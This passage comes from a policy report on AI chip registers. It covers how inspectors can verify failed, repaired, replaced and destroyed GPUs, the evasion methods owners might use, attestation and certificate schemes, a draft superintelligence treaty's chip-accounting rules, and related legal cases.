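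Small-scale cheating is harder to catch. An owner who hides 10 chips a year among 1,000 real failures has a 55% chance of getting past a sample of 57. If the owner does this for five years, the chance of detection rises to about 95%, but by then 50 chips have been hidden. That would matter little for most purposes people have in mind for a chip register, though it depends on what 50 chips can do.

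The calculation holds only if the inspector can rely on several facts about the sample. First, the owner must have finalized the list of dead chips before the draw and had no influence over which chips were drawn. An owner who can suggest which shelf to sample, or who learns which chips were chosen a week ahead, can make sure those chips are dead.

The inspector must also see every chip drawn. If the owner says that one is temporarily unavailable, the inspector has to count it as a finding until it turns up, because the 50 false declarations include absent chips. Under advance replacement, most of the dead chips would be gone by the time of an annual visit, so inspectors would have to either examine chips throughout the year or follow them to the vendor. In the illustrative cluster, with 5,000 removals a year, 59 randomly timed examinations, or just over one a week, would give about a 95%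 chance of finding a problem if 5% of the removals were false.

An owner could buy broken GPUs cheaply as scrap and present them in place of its working ones, so the inspector has to match the die itself, not just the board's serial number, to its entry in the register.

Finally, the inspector has to be able to tell a broken chip from a working one. If the test missed half of the working chips, the sample would have to grow from 57 to about 115. A dishonest owner could also remove one small part from the board so that the unit doesn't start, then put it back after the inspector leaves. A failure to start is therefore not enough evidence to take a chip off the owner's total. The inspector should test the die separately or, if that isn't possible, keep the unit under seal.

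Finding that one chip declared failed still works doesn't prove that the owner lied. If technicians recorded the wrong chip in 1% of cases, 10 of the 1,000 declarations would be false by accident, and a sample of 57 would include at least one of them about 45% of the time. But an honest mix-up usually leaves a trace. If a technician recorded a working chip instead of its failed neighbour, the inspector should find that neighbour broken and unreported. If all the neighbours work, an honest mix-up is less likely.

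### Replica servers in a warehouse

US prosecutors have described an inspection that failed on nearly all of these points. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to divert servers containing NVIDIA chips to China. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a press release from the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their end user. It also alleges that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

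According to the US Attorney's Office, when the manufacturer's compliance team wanted to see the servers, the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer claimed to store the real ones, including a rented warehouse that the manufacturer audited in August 2025. Some of the replicas were allegedly used again for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before that inspection, prosecutors say, surveillance cameras recorded one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers.

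The auditors were allegedly part of the problem. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports prosecutors' claim that Sun sent photos and videos of the replicas to an auditor who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for. A summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, adds that another defendant managed access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped produce false leases to make the buyer appear to have enough data-centre space for all its purchases.

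Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, which The Indian Express, in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. He will be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. His trial is set for March 2027, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, had not appeared in court when Sun pleaded guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant. In November 2026 Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said that it was also investigating the company and complained of limited cooperation, which the company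 disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

If the allegations are true, the auditors in August 2025 could have counted every box, compared every sticker with the purchase records and found nothing wrong. Switching on a few servers would have been far more effective. If half the boxes in a warehouse held replicas, an inspector who opened five at random and requested a signed report from each server's chips would have a 97% chance of finding at least one replica.

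The inspector could use that test because the buyer claimed that the servers worked and were in storage. Deception would have been easier if the buyer had claimed that they had burnt out, because the inspector would not have expected them to start, and a replica doesn't start either. To expose a replica, the inspector would then have to open the case and look for a die with the right fused number.

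## Returning a repaired chip to the record

Passing attestation is good evidence that a repaired chip is genuine and runs known firmware. It doesn't show whether this is the chip the owner removed, where it has been, or why its reports may differ from the old ones. Re-enrolment has to settle these questions before the chip goes back into service under its old history. A first enrolment has no history to compare with, and a restart doesn't raise these questions because the chip never left its server.

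### How Intel tells new, restarted and replaced processors apart

Intel already runs a system that separates similar events for server processors. Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components* covers SGX, a protected mode on its processors that supports remote attestation. The processors in one server share a set of secret keys. Each encrypts a copy for itself, and the server's startup software stores the copies. At every start, the software checks which copies it has:

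| Event | Stored copies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| First start | None that fit | The processors generate new shared keys. Intel's registration service checks every processor before the server can attest |
| Restart | All fit | The server uses the existing keys and needs no registration |
| Processor added or replaced | One is missing or doesn't fit | SGX stays off until Intel's service has approved the new processor and the server has restarted |
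| Server recycled | The owner has deleted them | Same as a first start, with new keys |

The procedure for replacing a processor in a server is the closest to re-enrolment. Intel's service checks that the new processor's own certificate has not been revoked, then signs a certificate admitting the processor to the server. The other processors share their keys with it only after it proves that it holds the right private key.

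This works well for a customer who wants to know whether a server is trustworthy today, but it leaves large gaps in the server's history. Intel treats the removal of a processor as a normal restart. If the same processor came back a month later and its stored copy was still there, the server could probably start normally, with no sign of the absence. An owner can also avoid the replacement procedure by deleting all the copies, which makes the server register as if it were new. A register that copied this design would have to record removals separately and link each server's successive identities through the processors inside it.

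### Seven checks

In the example record, the owner received the repaired H100, now on board M2, on 1 December and put it back into service on 3 December. Most of the re-enrolment work happens in those two days.

Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommend testing newly received machines on a quarantine network. The same precaution makes sense for a returned chip, which has been out of the owner's control for weeks. The checks could then run in this order:

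1. Match the identity. The chip signs a nonce, and the verifier compares its device identity key with the one in the old entry. Board M2 is new to that entry, so the verifier also looks for the vendor's signed record of the move.
2. Check the custody record. Every handover should have a date and two signatures, with no unexplained time between them. A gap calls for an inspector to identify the chip again, and the gap stays on record even if the inspector finds nothing wrong.
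3. Confirm that the vendor has closed any debug access it opened for the repair.
4. Attest afresh. The verifier sends a new nonce once the chip is in its final slot with the firmware it will run. A test result from the depot is no substitute, because the chip has since spent days in a crate and on a shelf.
5. Explain every changed measurement. The verifier compares the new report with the manufacturer's expected values and with the chip's own last good report. Each difference needs a signed reason.
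6. Lift the hold. The manufacturer releases the chip's device certificate. Up to this point the verifier has to accept "on hold" as the right answer about that certificate.
7. Log the return, with the new board, slot and firmware versions and the measurements to expect from now on. The old values stay in the entry with an end date.

If the key in the first check doesn't match the key on file, the owner has received a different chip. That chip needs its own entry, and somebody has to find out what happened to the chip that was sent for repair.

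A chip that fails any other check keeps the status "removed" and still counts towards its owner's total. The owner can run it anyway, with confidential computing switched off. The register's rules should therefore set a deadline for settling a failed check, or an owner could keep a working chip listed as "removed" indefinitely.

In the illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips, 4,000 of the 5,000 removed each year come back, or about 11 a day. Software can match keys, send nonces and compare measurements at that rate. People would mainly handle the exceptions, so the scheme depends on keeping unexplained differences rare.

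### Debug access opened for a repair

Debug access lets an engineer pause a processor, read its internal state or change its settings. A vendor may need it to trace a fault. An attacker with the same access might be able to read secret keys or load code that the chip doesn't measure, so manufacturers normally disable debug access before shipping a chip to a customer.

A chip should fail re-enrolment if its attestation results show that debugging is still on. A status of "off" doesn't by itself prove that nobody used debug access to copy the chip's keys. The chip signs its report with a key, so another device with a copy could sign a report with the same status.

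The vendor has to supply the missing evidence in a signed statement of which debug functions its engineers opened, when they opened and closed them, and whether any of those functions could access the keys. If the keys were inaccessible throughout the repair, a status of "off" in the fresh report is good evidence.

If the keys were accessible, the verifier should assume that somebody may have copied them. A reversible hold is then too weak, and the vendor can't easily replace a key that is fused into the die. The chip might have to return to service unable to attest, and inspectors would then have to check it in person.

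Whether debug access reaches the keys depends mostly on the chip's design, so an independent laboratory could determine this once for each chip model. That would be far less work than investigating every returned chip.

### When a repair changes the measurements

A repair can also make a sound chip fail attestation. In entry 2 of the example record, diagnostics had blown fuses to switch off a faulty memory channel, so the chip no longer matched the old driver's expected values. NVIDIA introduced this repair on certain GPUs in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, partly to avoid unnecessary returns.

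NVIDIA lists five affected versions of its 550 driver series and advises customers to upgrade. Customers who see failures before upgrading can show their security teams NVIDIA's advisory as evidence that the cause is a known hardware change and not a breach.

But a general advisory can't show that a particular chip had the repair. NVIDIA writes only that a failure "might be caused by" the repair. Suppose, using invented numbers, that diagnostics have switched off a channel on 500 chips in the illustrative cluster, and that somebody has tampered with one other chip in a way that also produces a mismatch. A verifier using an affected driver's expected values reports 501 failures. Rejecting all 501 chips makes 500 sound ones unusable for confidential work until the owner upgrades, while accepting them all because of the advisory means accepting the tampered chip too. With a signed notice for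 each of the 500 repairs, there would be only one unexplained failure to investigate.

The verifier could narrow the problem by accepting mismatches only in the measurements that depend on the memory channels, but NVIDIA's advisory doesn't identify which of the 64 records in an H100's report those are. The advisory is also slightly unclear about which drivers are affected, because the range in its title ends at 550.90.12 while the list inside includes 550.113. A security team can resolve that by email, but verification software needs exact values.

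A useful notice would name the chip by its device identity key, give the date and type of repair, and list the new values of the measurements that changed. Deciding who should sign it is harder. The diagnostics run before a chip is returned, so the repair may succeed without the chip ever reaching NVIDIA. A notice signed only by the owner would be another claim from the party with the most to gain. NVIDIA could instead sign based on two reports from the chip, one from before the repair and one from after. It designed the chip, so it can presumably work out how switching off a given channel should change the measurements.

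Upgrading the driver solves the customer's problem, but the register still needs a record of the repair. NVIDIA doesn't explain how the newer drivers accommodate repaired chips. If the company added more acceptable values to its list, any Hopper chip could report them and pass, even if nobody had recorded a repair. The fifth check therefore includes a comparison with the chip's last good report. A measurement that is acceptable in general but new for this chip should prompt a request for the notice.

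Reports are easiest to compare when only one thing has changed between them. An operator who repairs a chip and updates its driver on the same afternoon can separate the two changes by collecting one report after the repair and another after the update. This separation is harder on some devices. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, one certificate in the BlueField-3, a network processor for data centres, has a single hash that covers both the hardware configuration and the first firmware to run. A new hash therefore doesn't show which of the two changed. The verifier can still identify the device from a separate factory certificate stored in write-protected memory.

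Because this repair is permanent, a Hopper chip that has lost a memory channel should never again report the measurements it had with all its channels, at least under the same firmware. If it does, either the repair notice named the wrong chip or another device is answering with the same key. The verifier can catch this only if the old values have an end date.

### Google's signed policy for each machine

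Google can deliver such notices automatically inside its own data centres. Its *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) deals with servers with several attesting parts, such as the main processor and a network card, each of which measures its own section of the machine. The text doesn't mention accelerators, but a GPU with its own signing key would fit the same scheme.

Each machine has a policy, a signed file that lists what every attesting part should report. A repair leads to a new policy:

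1. When someone assembles or repairs the machine, Google's fleet-management software updates a hardware model, which lists the parts that should be inside.
2. The software combines the hardware model with the firmware and other programs that the machine should run, and produces a policy from the two.
3. It signs the policy and stores it on the machine itself. A verifier can then read it there, without depending on a central database that might be down.
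4. Google revokes the old policy by its serial number and sends verifiers an updated revocation list.
5. Before the machine gets any work, a verifier reads the policy, checks its signature against the local revocation list, and sends a nonce to each part. Only a machine whose parts all match the policy receives jobs and user data.

Because the policy belongs to one machine, it could list a repaired Hopper chip's new measurements for that chip alone. Every other chip would still have to match its own values. This would avoid having to either reject sound chips or accept any chip that looks repaired.

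The machine stores its own policy, so without revocation someone could restore an old policy file and have the machine checked against an outdated description. Verifiers rely on local copies of the revocation list, so an old policy may still work for a short time until the new list reaches them, although Google can send urgent updates.

The policy also lists each part's hardware identity separately from its position in the machine. Google's automated repair systems use the position to find a part, and its verifiers use the identity to check that the right part is installed. If a technician put a different GPU into a slot and nobody updated the hardware model, attestation would fail even if the new GPU was genuine.

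Google reports that bugs in software updates cause most failures, so its repair system first tries to reinstall the machine's software automatically. That is sensible for a company that wants its servers back. But for a register, the failed report should be stored before anything is reinstalled, because it may be the only evidence that somebody swapped a part.

An outsider could not adopt this system unchanged, because Google owns and repairs the machines, writes the policies and checks the machines against them. Its verifiers can establish that a machine matches Google's records, but an inspector who doubted those records would learn little from that. A shared register could use the same mechanism but divide the signing between parties, so that a new policy took effect only after the vendor had signed for the repair and the verifier had matched the chip's key. The register should also archive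 old policies, which Google describes revoking but not archiving, because together they would form a dated history of what was in each machine.

(Google's text dates from May 2024, and the company warns that its systems may have changed since.)

### Platform and delta certificates

Companies that don't build their own fleet software can use a standard format, the platform certificate, for the same kind of description. A platform certificate is a signed statement that a particular machine contains a particular root of trust, the hardware its attestation relies on. In most servers, the root of trust is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. The certificate can also list the machine's components with their makers, models and serial numbers.

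The list may be wrong after a repair, and Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) introduced the delta platform certificate for such changes. A delta certificate lists only what has been added, removed or modified. It names the certificate it amends, which can be the original or an earlier delta, so successive repairs produce a chain. The serial number, if there is one, and the expiry date must match those of the amended certificate, and the issuer must verify that the changes are described correctly.

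As an example, take a server whose original certificate lists eight GPUs, A to H. GPU C fails, and the owner installs a spare, J:

- Original: A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H
- First delta: remove C, add J
- Second delta, when C comes back from repair: remove J, add C

A verifier works out which chips should be in the server by starting with the original certificate and applying the deltas in order. The result is the original eight chips, but the chain also shows that C was away and that J took its place. A single certificate that the owner rewrote after each repair would not show this.

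The chain is complete only if the owner reports every change. A check can detect a missing delta certificate only while the parts in the server differ from the list. If C left the server and came back between two checks, and the owner issued no delta certificates, the server would match its original certificate and nothing would show that C had been gone.

A delta certificate cannot cover a repair that replaced the TPM. The Trusted Computing Group instead lists TPM replacement as a reason to revoke the platform certificate. Replacing a main board that has the TPM attached could therefore end the server's chain even though all eight GPUs stayed the same, which is another reason to track chips separately from servers.

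The platform certificate format may soon suit accelerators better. The 2020 version lets a component's entry refer to a separate certificate for that component, so a server's certificate could point to one for each GPU. Version 2.1, which the Trusted Computing Group published in January 2026, also covers roots of trust based on DICE, the method for deriving device keys from a factory secret. A manufacturer could then treat the GPU as a platform whose root of trust is in the die. Replacing the board would require a delta certificate, and replacing the die would require a new platform certificate. This matches the rule that a chip keeps its identity as long as it has the same die.

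Under version 2.1 anyone can issue a platform certificate, and verifiers decide whose certificates to trust. The US government's *Procurement Acceptance Testing Guide* recommends that resellers issue a delta certificate when they change a machine's hardware. For repairs, the NIST project run by Diamond and colleagues demonstrated three arrangements on laptops and servers, which differ mainly in who vouches for the change:

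| Arrangement | Who reports the change | Who signs the new record |
|---|---|---|
| Delta certificate | Owner | Usually the owner |
| Intel's supply-chain service | Owner, by uploading the new configuration | Intel |
| Dell's servers | Dell's technician, using Dell's tools | Dell |

All three are adequate for an owner who wants to keep track of its own machines. An outside inspector should give the owner's delta certificate about as much weight as any other statement from the owner. Intel's signature adds less than it seems to, because Intel signs a configuration that the owner's administrator collected. Dell's arrangement is the strongest because its technician is at the machine and does not need to rely on the owner's account, although the inspector then has to trust Dell.

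The project also tested whether the tools would notice a swapped component, but only by simulation. In one test, the team gave a laptop the component file or certificate meant for a different laptop. In a second test, it changed the hardware of a virtual machine. The tools detected the mismatch each time. Diamond and colleagues state that their analysis was not a red-team exercise, in which testers try to defeat a system as an attacker would. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the tools would catch an owner who deliberately supplies false component data.

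Much of that data consists of serial numbers that software reads from the components. The project's Seagate hard drives provided better proof of identity because each had its own certificate and signed a fresh challenge, much as a GPU does. If a delta certificate included a replacement GPU's device identity key as well as its serial number, a verifier could check the new part without relying on the owner's software.

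### Replacement and refurbished units

When a GPU fails, the operator often gets a different one back. The swap makes little difference to the people running the cluster, because the slot is full again, but the two chips need separate histories in the register.

| | Repaired unit returns | Replacement fills the old slot | Refurbished unit goes to a new customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | The one the owner removed | A different one | Known to the register, new to this owner |
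| Entry | The old entry continues | The replacement's own entry | The old entry continues under a new owner |
| Key to look for | The one in the owner's old entry | One that differs from the old chip's | One in an entry for the vendor's stock |

A replacement chip takes over only the old chip's position. Under advance replacement, both chips count towards the owner's total until the vendor signs for the return. If the illustrative cluster replaced all 5,000 removed chips a year this way and took ten days to return each old one, about 137 old chips would count alongside their replacements at any moment. A surplus that stays around that level is harmless, but if it kept growing, inspectors would want to know why the old chips weren't reaching the vendor.

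A replacement chip may come from the vendor's stock of repaired units, in which case the register already has an entry for its die. Whoever enrols the chip should therefore search the register for its key before creating an entry. If the existing entry shows the chip in the vendor's stock, the vendor signs the transfer and the history continues. If the entry shows the chip in service with another owner, something has gone wrong. A first enrolment is appropriate only if the search finds nothing and the vendor confirms that the chip is new.

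Refurbished chips sold to a new customer should go through most of the same checks as chips returning to their old owner. The new customer has good reason to ask about past repairs. A Hopper GPU with a memory channel switched off, for instance, has less memory than it did when new. The previous owner may not want to reveal where the chip ran or what went wrong, but the new customer needs only the repair notices and current measurements. An inspector can keep access to the rest of the record.

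The vendor also has to remove whatever the last owner installed. The NVIDIA BlueField-3, for example, has space for customers' certificate chains alongside the manufacturer's own. If a former customer's chain stayed on a refurbished device, a verifier that accepted that chain could wrongly identify the device as part of the former customer's fleet. The register should identify chips through the manufacturer's chain, which stays on the device when the owner changes.

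Intel's reset for recycled servers gives each server new shared keys, so the next owner starts with an identity that doesn't depend on the old one. This helps privacy but can break the continuity of the record, because an outsider would count the recycled server as new unless Intel or someone else links the two identities through the individual processors.

### What happened while the chip was away

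A chip can pass all seven checks even if somebody altered or used it while it was away. The repair notices, Google's policies and the platform certificates describe what a machine should contain before or after a repair. For the time in between, the verifier has only the custody record and what the vendor chooses to disclose.

Measurements cover firmware and parts of the hardware configuration. They wouldn't necessarily change if somebody soldered a small device to the board to read its signals, and they wouldn't change if somebody copied the key. An inspector could compare the board with photographs or X-rays of a known good one, but that would be expensive for 4,000 returns a year, and the vendor would have to explain many harmless differences on a board it had just rebuilt.

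Sensors that detect opening are cheaper. HP laptops in the NIST project had one that detects when someone removes the cover, and they keep a history of these events in hardware. In the demonstration by Diamond and colleagues, removing the cover disabled the laptop until an administrator unlocked it. An accelerator would need a sensor that works while the board has no power. The repair itself would trigger the sensor, so the useful evidence would be the number of openings. If the vendor reported opening a module once and the sensor had recorded two openings, someone would have to explain the extra opening.

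To detect use, the manufacturer could put a running-time counter in the chip's signed reports. The verifier would subtract the last value before removal from the first value afterwards and compare the difference with the vendor's declared test time. The H100 in the example was away from 3 November to 3 December. If it was dead until the vendor repaired it on 24 November, it could have run for at most about nine days, or 216 hours. A counter that had advanced by 500 hours would show that the chip had been running before its supposed repair and the owner's failure report was probably false.

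Undetected use is the less serious of the two problems. About 411 chips in the illustrative cluster are away at any moment, so even if all of them were secretly running, they would add only 0.4% to the cluster's computing power. Alteration is more serious because its effects can last after the chip returns. Someone who spends an afternoon copying a chip's key can use it for years, while the original chip goes back to its slot and passes every check.

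## Retiring a chip and showing that it was destroyed

Each year 1,000 chips leave the illustrative cluster for good, and the operator might describe all of them as "retired". But people use that word for four different events, and only the last reliably stops a chip from computing:

- The owner takes the chip off its books.
- The manufacturer revokes the chip's device certificate.
- Someone erases the chip's keys.
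- Someone physically destroys the chip.

| Event | What it prevents | Can the chip still compute? | Can a verifier still recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the books | The owner counting it as an asset | Yes | Yes |
| Certificate revoked | Trust from customers who check attestation | Yes | Yes, by its key |
| Data keys erased | A later holder reading the old owner's data | Yes | Yes |
| Identity key erased | Anyone extracting the key from the chip later | Yes | Not by attestation |
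| Hardware destroyed | All further computing | No | No |

Writing off a chip is an accounting decision. An owner may write off thousands of working chips on the same day because it has concluded that newer chips do the same work more cheaply.

Revocation affects only people who check certificates, so a revoked chip can still compute for everyone else.

Erasing keys appears twice in the table because a chip can hold keys for different purposes, one of which is protecting data. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) gives the US government's guidance on removing data from equipment before disposal. One method is cryptographic erase, which destroys the key to encrypted data so that nobody can read what remains. NIST (2025), which publishes the guidance, says the new edition refers readers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, for wiping the keys themselves.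 An owner that wipes its data keys before selling a server protects its customers without affecting the register.

An owner could erase the device identity key, citing good security practice, and the chip could then run for years without a verifier being able to recognise it remotely. Only an inspector who read the fused number on site, or possibly someone with a stored fingerprint of the chip, could still identify it. On the H100 the identity key is burned into fuses, so erasing it would mean altering them, and it is unclear whether an owner can do that. A register's rules should forbid erasing the identity key of any chip that will run again. If a chip will be shredded, the owner should wait to erase the key until an inspector has identified the chip.

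Proof of destruction has to start while the chip is still whole, because fragments can't sign a nonce and an inspector who arrives afterwards may be unable to tell which chip they came from.

### Counting every broken chip as a working one

Under one proposal, no one would need to establish whether a chip is really dead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that thinks AI development is likely to end in catastrophe on its present course. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the training of AI systems above a set amount of computation. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a facility declared to the coalition's technical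 body.

Article V of the draft sets the rules for keeping track of chips:

- Each country submits a register of these groups of chips within 120 days. It gives their location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available. The country updates the register at least every 90 days.
- A country gives at least 14 days' notice before any planned transfer. The technical body has to approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it.
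- Broken, defective and surplus chips count as functional until the technical body has coordinated the certification of their destruction.
- Nobody destroys a chip without oversight, and nobody salvages or resells components from a decommissioned chip without permission.

The draft leaves the contents of the destruction certificate to an annex that has yet to be written.

Most of the commentary on Article V explains why chips should be concentrated in declared facilities. A few large sites are easier for inspectors to watch than many small ones, and easier for other countries to disable if the owner breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues also consider the security of current chips too weak for remote monitoring. The only feasible alternative they see at present is destroying all existing stockpiles, and they judge that the benefits of doing so would not clearly justify the cost. They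 expect that better built-in security might take two to five years to develop, after which owners might not need to concentrate their chips.

The commentary cites inspections under earlier treaties as precedent for the rule on broken chips but gives no separate argument for it, although there are at least three good ones.

The rule makes false failure reports pointless, because the owner's total stays the same whether or not the chip is dead.

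It also covers chips that are only temporarily broken, because stored units with burnt power circuits contain dies that could be repaired.

The third argument comes from Article VI of the draft, which allows the coalition to cap yearly chip production at a level that replaces ageing chips and permits modest growth. If an owner could write off 1,000 working chips a year and claim a replacement for each, it would have 5,000 extra chips after five years, even though every new chip came from a monitored factory.

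If dead chips count as functional, a repair shop with 17 dead H100s would exceed the limit of 16 and have to be a declared facility. That seems right for a vendor's main depot, which may hold hundreds of repairable dies, but it would be a heavy burden for a small workshop or scrap dealer. These businesses couldn't avoid it by splitting their stock between two buildings, because the draft forbids dividing up chips to evade the limit.

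### What the strict rule would cost

Storage is probably the smallest cost. With one inspection a year, an average of 500 dead chips would be awaiting inspection in the illustrative cluster. Quarterly visits would reduce this to 125, and monthly visits to about 42. Even 500 modules is only the number in about 63 eight-chip servers. A locked room with a camera would be enough, and the owner would mainly pay for security and the inspectors' time.

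The 14-day notice period is more of a problem. Under the advance replacement arrangement described earlier, NVIDIA's customers typically have ten days to return a broken unit after the new one arrives. An operator would miss that deadline unless it gave notice before the replacement arrived. The draft exempts emergency transfers, but only those made for safety or security reasons.

A chip that goes to the vendor and comes back needs two notices, which in the worst case would add 28 days to its absence. For the 4,000 chips that return to the illustrative cluster each year, the extra time would keep about 307 more chips idle at any moment:

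4,000 × 28 / 365 ≈ 307

At the price in the MIRI draft, that is nearly $10 million worth of H100s, or 0.3% of the cluster. The real delay would usually be shorter, since the vendor could give notice of the return while still working on the repair. The technical body could also approve in advance a weekly shipment to a known depot and let the operator name the chips on the day of each shipment.

The ban on salvage would waste some useful parts, but the technical body can authorise exceptions. It could grant a general permission for heat sinks, connectors and power circuits, because they can't compute. The die and its memory are the parts to control. They are bonded together in one package, so few workshops could reuse the memory alone. Destroying the whole package would therefore waste little.

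The effect on failure analysis is harder to estimate. To find out why a chip failed, engineers may have to cut its package open, which destroys it. Under the draft, they would need oversight to do that, and a rule that required failed chips to be shredded quickly could destroy evidence of a shared defect. On the Titan supercomputer, corroded resistors caused thousands of failures. The laboratory could sign for the few chips it needs, count them in its own total, and hand over the pieces when it has finished so that their destruction can be certified.

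The counting rule is the least burdensome part of Article V and provides most of its protection against false failure reports. A much less ambitious register could adopt it, and the status rules proposed earlier already count a removed chip in its owner's total. The notice periods and the salvage ban are harder to justify outside an agreement between states that expect each other to cheat.

### Registers that follow a chip to the end

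Lighter proposals rely on owners to report what happens to their chips, instead of requiring supervision of every step. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses an international register to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers. Manufacturers could add a physical identifier to each chip. The paper does not resolve the privacy questions, and suggests limiting the register to certain chips or to large volumes.

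A register of transfers has no obvious entry for a chip that its owner scraps on site, because nobody receives it. The chip register that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose has a similar problem. It would log serial numbers, ownership history, declared end use and transfers, and certified third parties would audit the facilities where high-risk chips run. These audits could confirm that a chip is present, but not that a missing chip was shredded.

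*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes an earlier proposal that would require owners to report decommissioning as well as possession and transfer. The paper also argues that authorities would notice if a large number of location-reporting chips stopped sending their location. But an owner who reported 50 working chips a month as decommissioned would probably not attract attention, because the reports would explain the missing signals. Mandatory reporting could even help such an owner if nobody checked the reports.

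*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a register that follows each chip from fabrication through deployment to destruction. It compares this to nuclear material accountancy and rates it feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips below 14 nanometres as of 2023. This concentration makes it easier to register chips when they are made, but it doesn't help when they are retired, because by then they are spread across data centres, repair depots and scrap dealers in many countries.

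A cheap alternative to destroying chips is to show that they are not operating. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips need racks, cooling and networking equipment to run, so an owner can show this by, for example, stacking them all on a table. An inspector can check the stack at a glance, and the owner can use the chips again if the rules change. But somebody has to keep watching the table, and a glance doesn't establish which chips are on it. The method suits chips awaiting destruction better than chips that an owner wants to remove from its total.

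### What a disposal certificate is worth

Companies already collect certificates when they dispose of computers, but these mostly concern data. The previous edition of NIST's guidance (Kissel, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2014) included a sample "Certificate of Sanitization". For most techniques, the 2025 edition refers readers to outside specifications: IEEE 2883, US National Security Agency specifications, or a standard the organisation has approved. A certificate that mentions only "NIST guidelines" therefore doesn't specify what was done to the device. Even a complete certificate shows only that the data are gone, and erasing the data from a GPU doesn't reduce its ability to compute.

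A case involving the bank Morgan Stanley shows that a certificate of destruction can mean little if nobody reads it. *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022) reports findings by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the firm neither admitted nor denied. According to the findings, the firm hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data to decommission thousands of hard drives and servers. The moving company sold thousands of devices to a third party, and some appeared on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. The firm had not recovered the vast majority of the devices.

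*Morgan Stanley pays millions more in wake of ITAD mishaps* (Paben, 2022) gives more detail from the SEC's order. The largest project covered 4,900 devices from two data centres in 2016. At first the moving company delivered the devices to a recycling firm, which logged each step in a database that the bank could consult but did not monitor. The moving company then switched, without the bank's approval, to a different buyer, which issued "certificates of indemnification". These stated only that the buyer had taken possession of the devices and assumed the risk of loss, but the moving company emailed them to the bank as certificates of destruction. According to the SEC, anyone at the bank who had read them would have seen that an unapproved firm was involved and that nobody was wiping the drives.

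The bank learned of the problem in October 2017, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma wrote that he had bought some of the drives online and could read the bank's data on them. The bank also had to trace about 8,000 backup tapes. The company that bought the tapes said in an email that it had sent them to a waste-to-energy plant, but the lot number the bank supplied didn't match the company's records. The SEC noted that the bank had only this email as evidence that the tapes had been destroyed.

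Another problem was that the original contract called for certificates of destruction but also required the recycling firm to wipe the devices and resell them, with 60% to 70% of the proceeds going to the bank. Even a genuine certificate could therefore have covered a working machine that was being resold.

One badly run project doesn't show how often disposal records are wrong. The bank was careless but had good reason to want the data gone, whereas the owner of a diverted chip would welcome a misleading certificate and might arrange one. The discovery also depended on customer data, which let the consultant recognise whose drives he had bought. A resold GPU would probably contain nothing that identified its previous owner.

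### Replacement parts under US export rules

US export law already requires the destruction or return of some replaced hardware. A company normally needs a licence to export controlled goods, but a licence exception lets it ship certain items without applying for one. The exception for repairs, known as RPL, appears in eCFR's *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, the government's online text of the regulations. As of August 2026 it set these conditions for replacement parts:

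- Each new part replaces one old part in equipment that the exporter or someone else exported lawfully.
- The new part doesn't improve the equipment's performance or other basic characteristics.
- Nobody exports parts to build up a stock of spares abroad, though a company may replenish an authorised stock as it uses the spares.
- The old part is either destroyed abroad or promptly returned to the supplier of the new one, or to a foreign firm under that supplier's control.

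License Exception RPL can cover advanced AI chips. eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* includes it among the few exceptions available for sending items controlled under 3A090 and 4A090, the categories for advanced AI chips and computers containing them, to a range of restricted destinations. RPL doesn't apply to every shipment. For example, the original licence may require a new licence for any replacement.

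A single GPU board probably counts as a part, because the definition includes circuit boards with components mounted on them. The definition excludes major subsystems made of several such assemblies, so an assembly of eight GPUs might not qualify. RPL's separate conditions for replacing whole pieces of defective equipment also require destruction or return.

If the old part goes back to the supplier, the supplier can identify it, but if someone destroys it abroad, the supplier may have only the customer's statement. RPL has a special record-keeping rule that requires exporters to keep a certification of the destruction or return. This rule applies to military items in the "600 series" and to certain detectors of explosives or concealed objects, but not to 3A090 or 4A090. General record-keeping duties still apply to AI chips.

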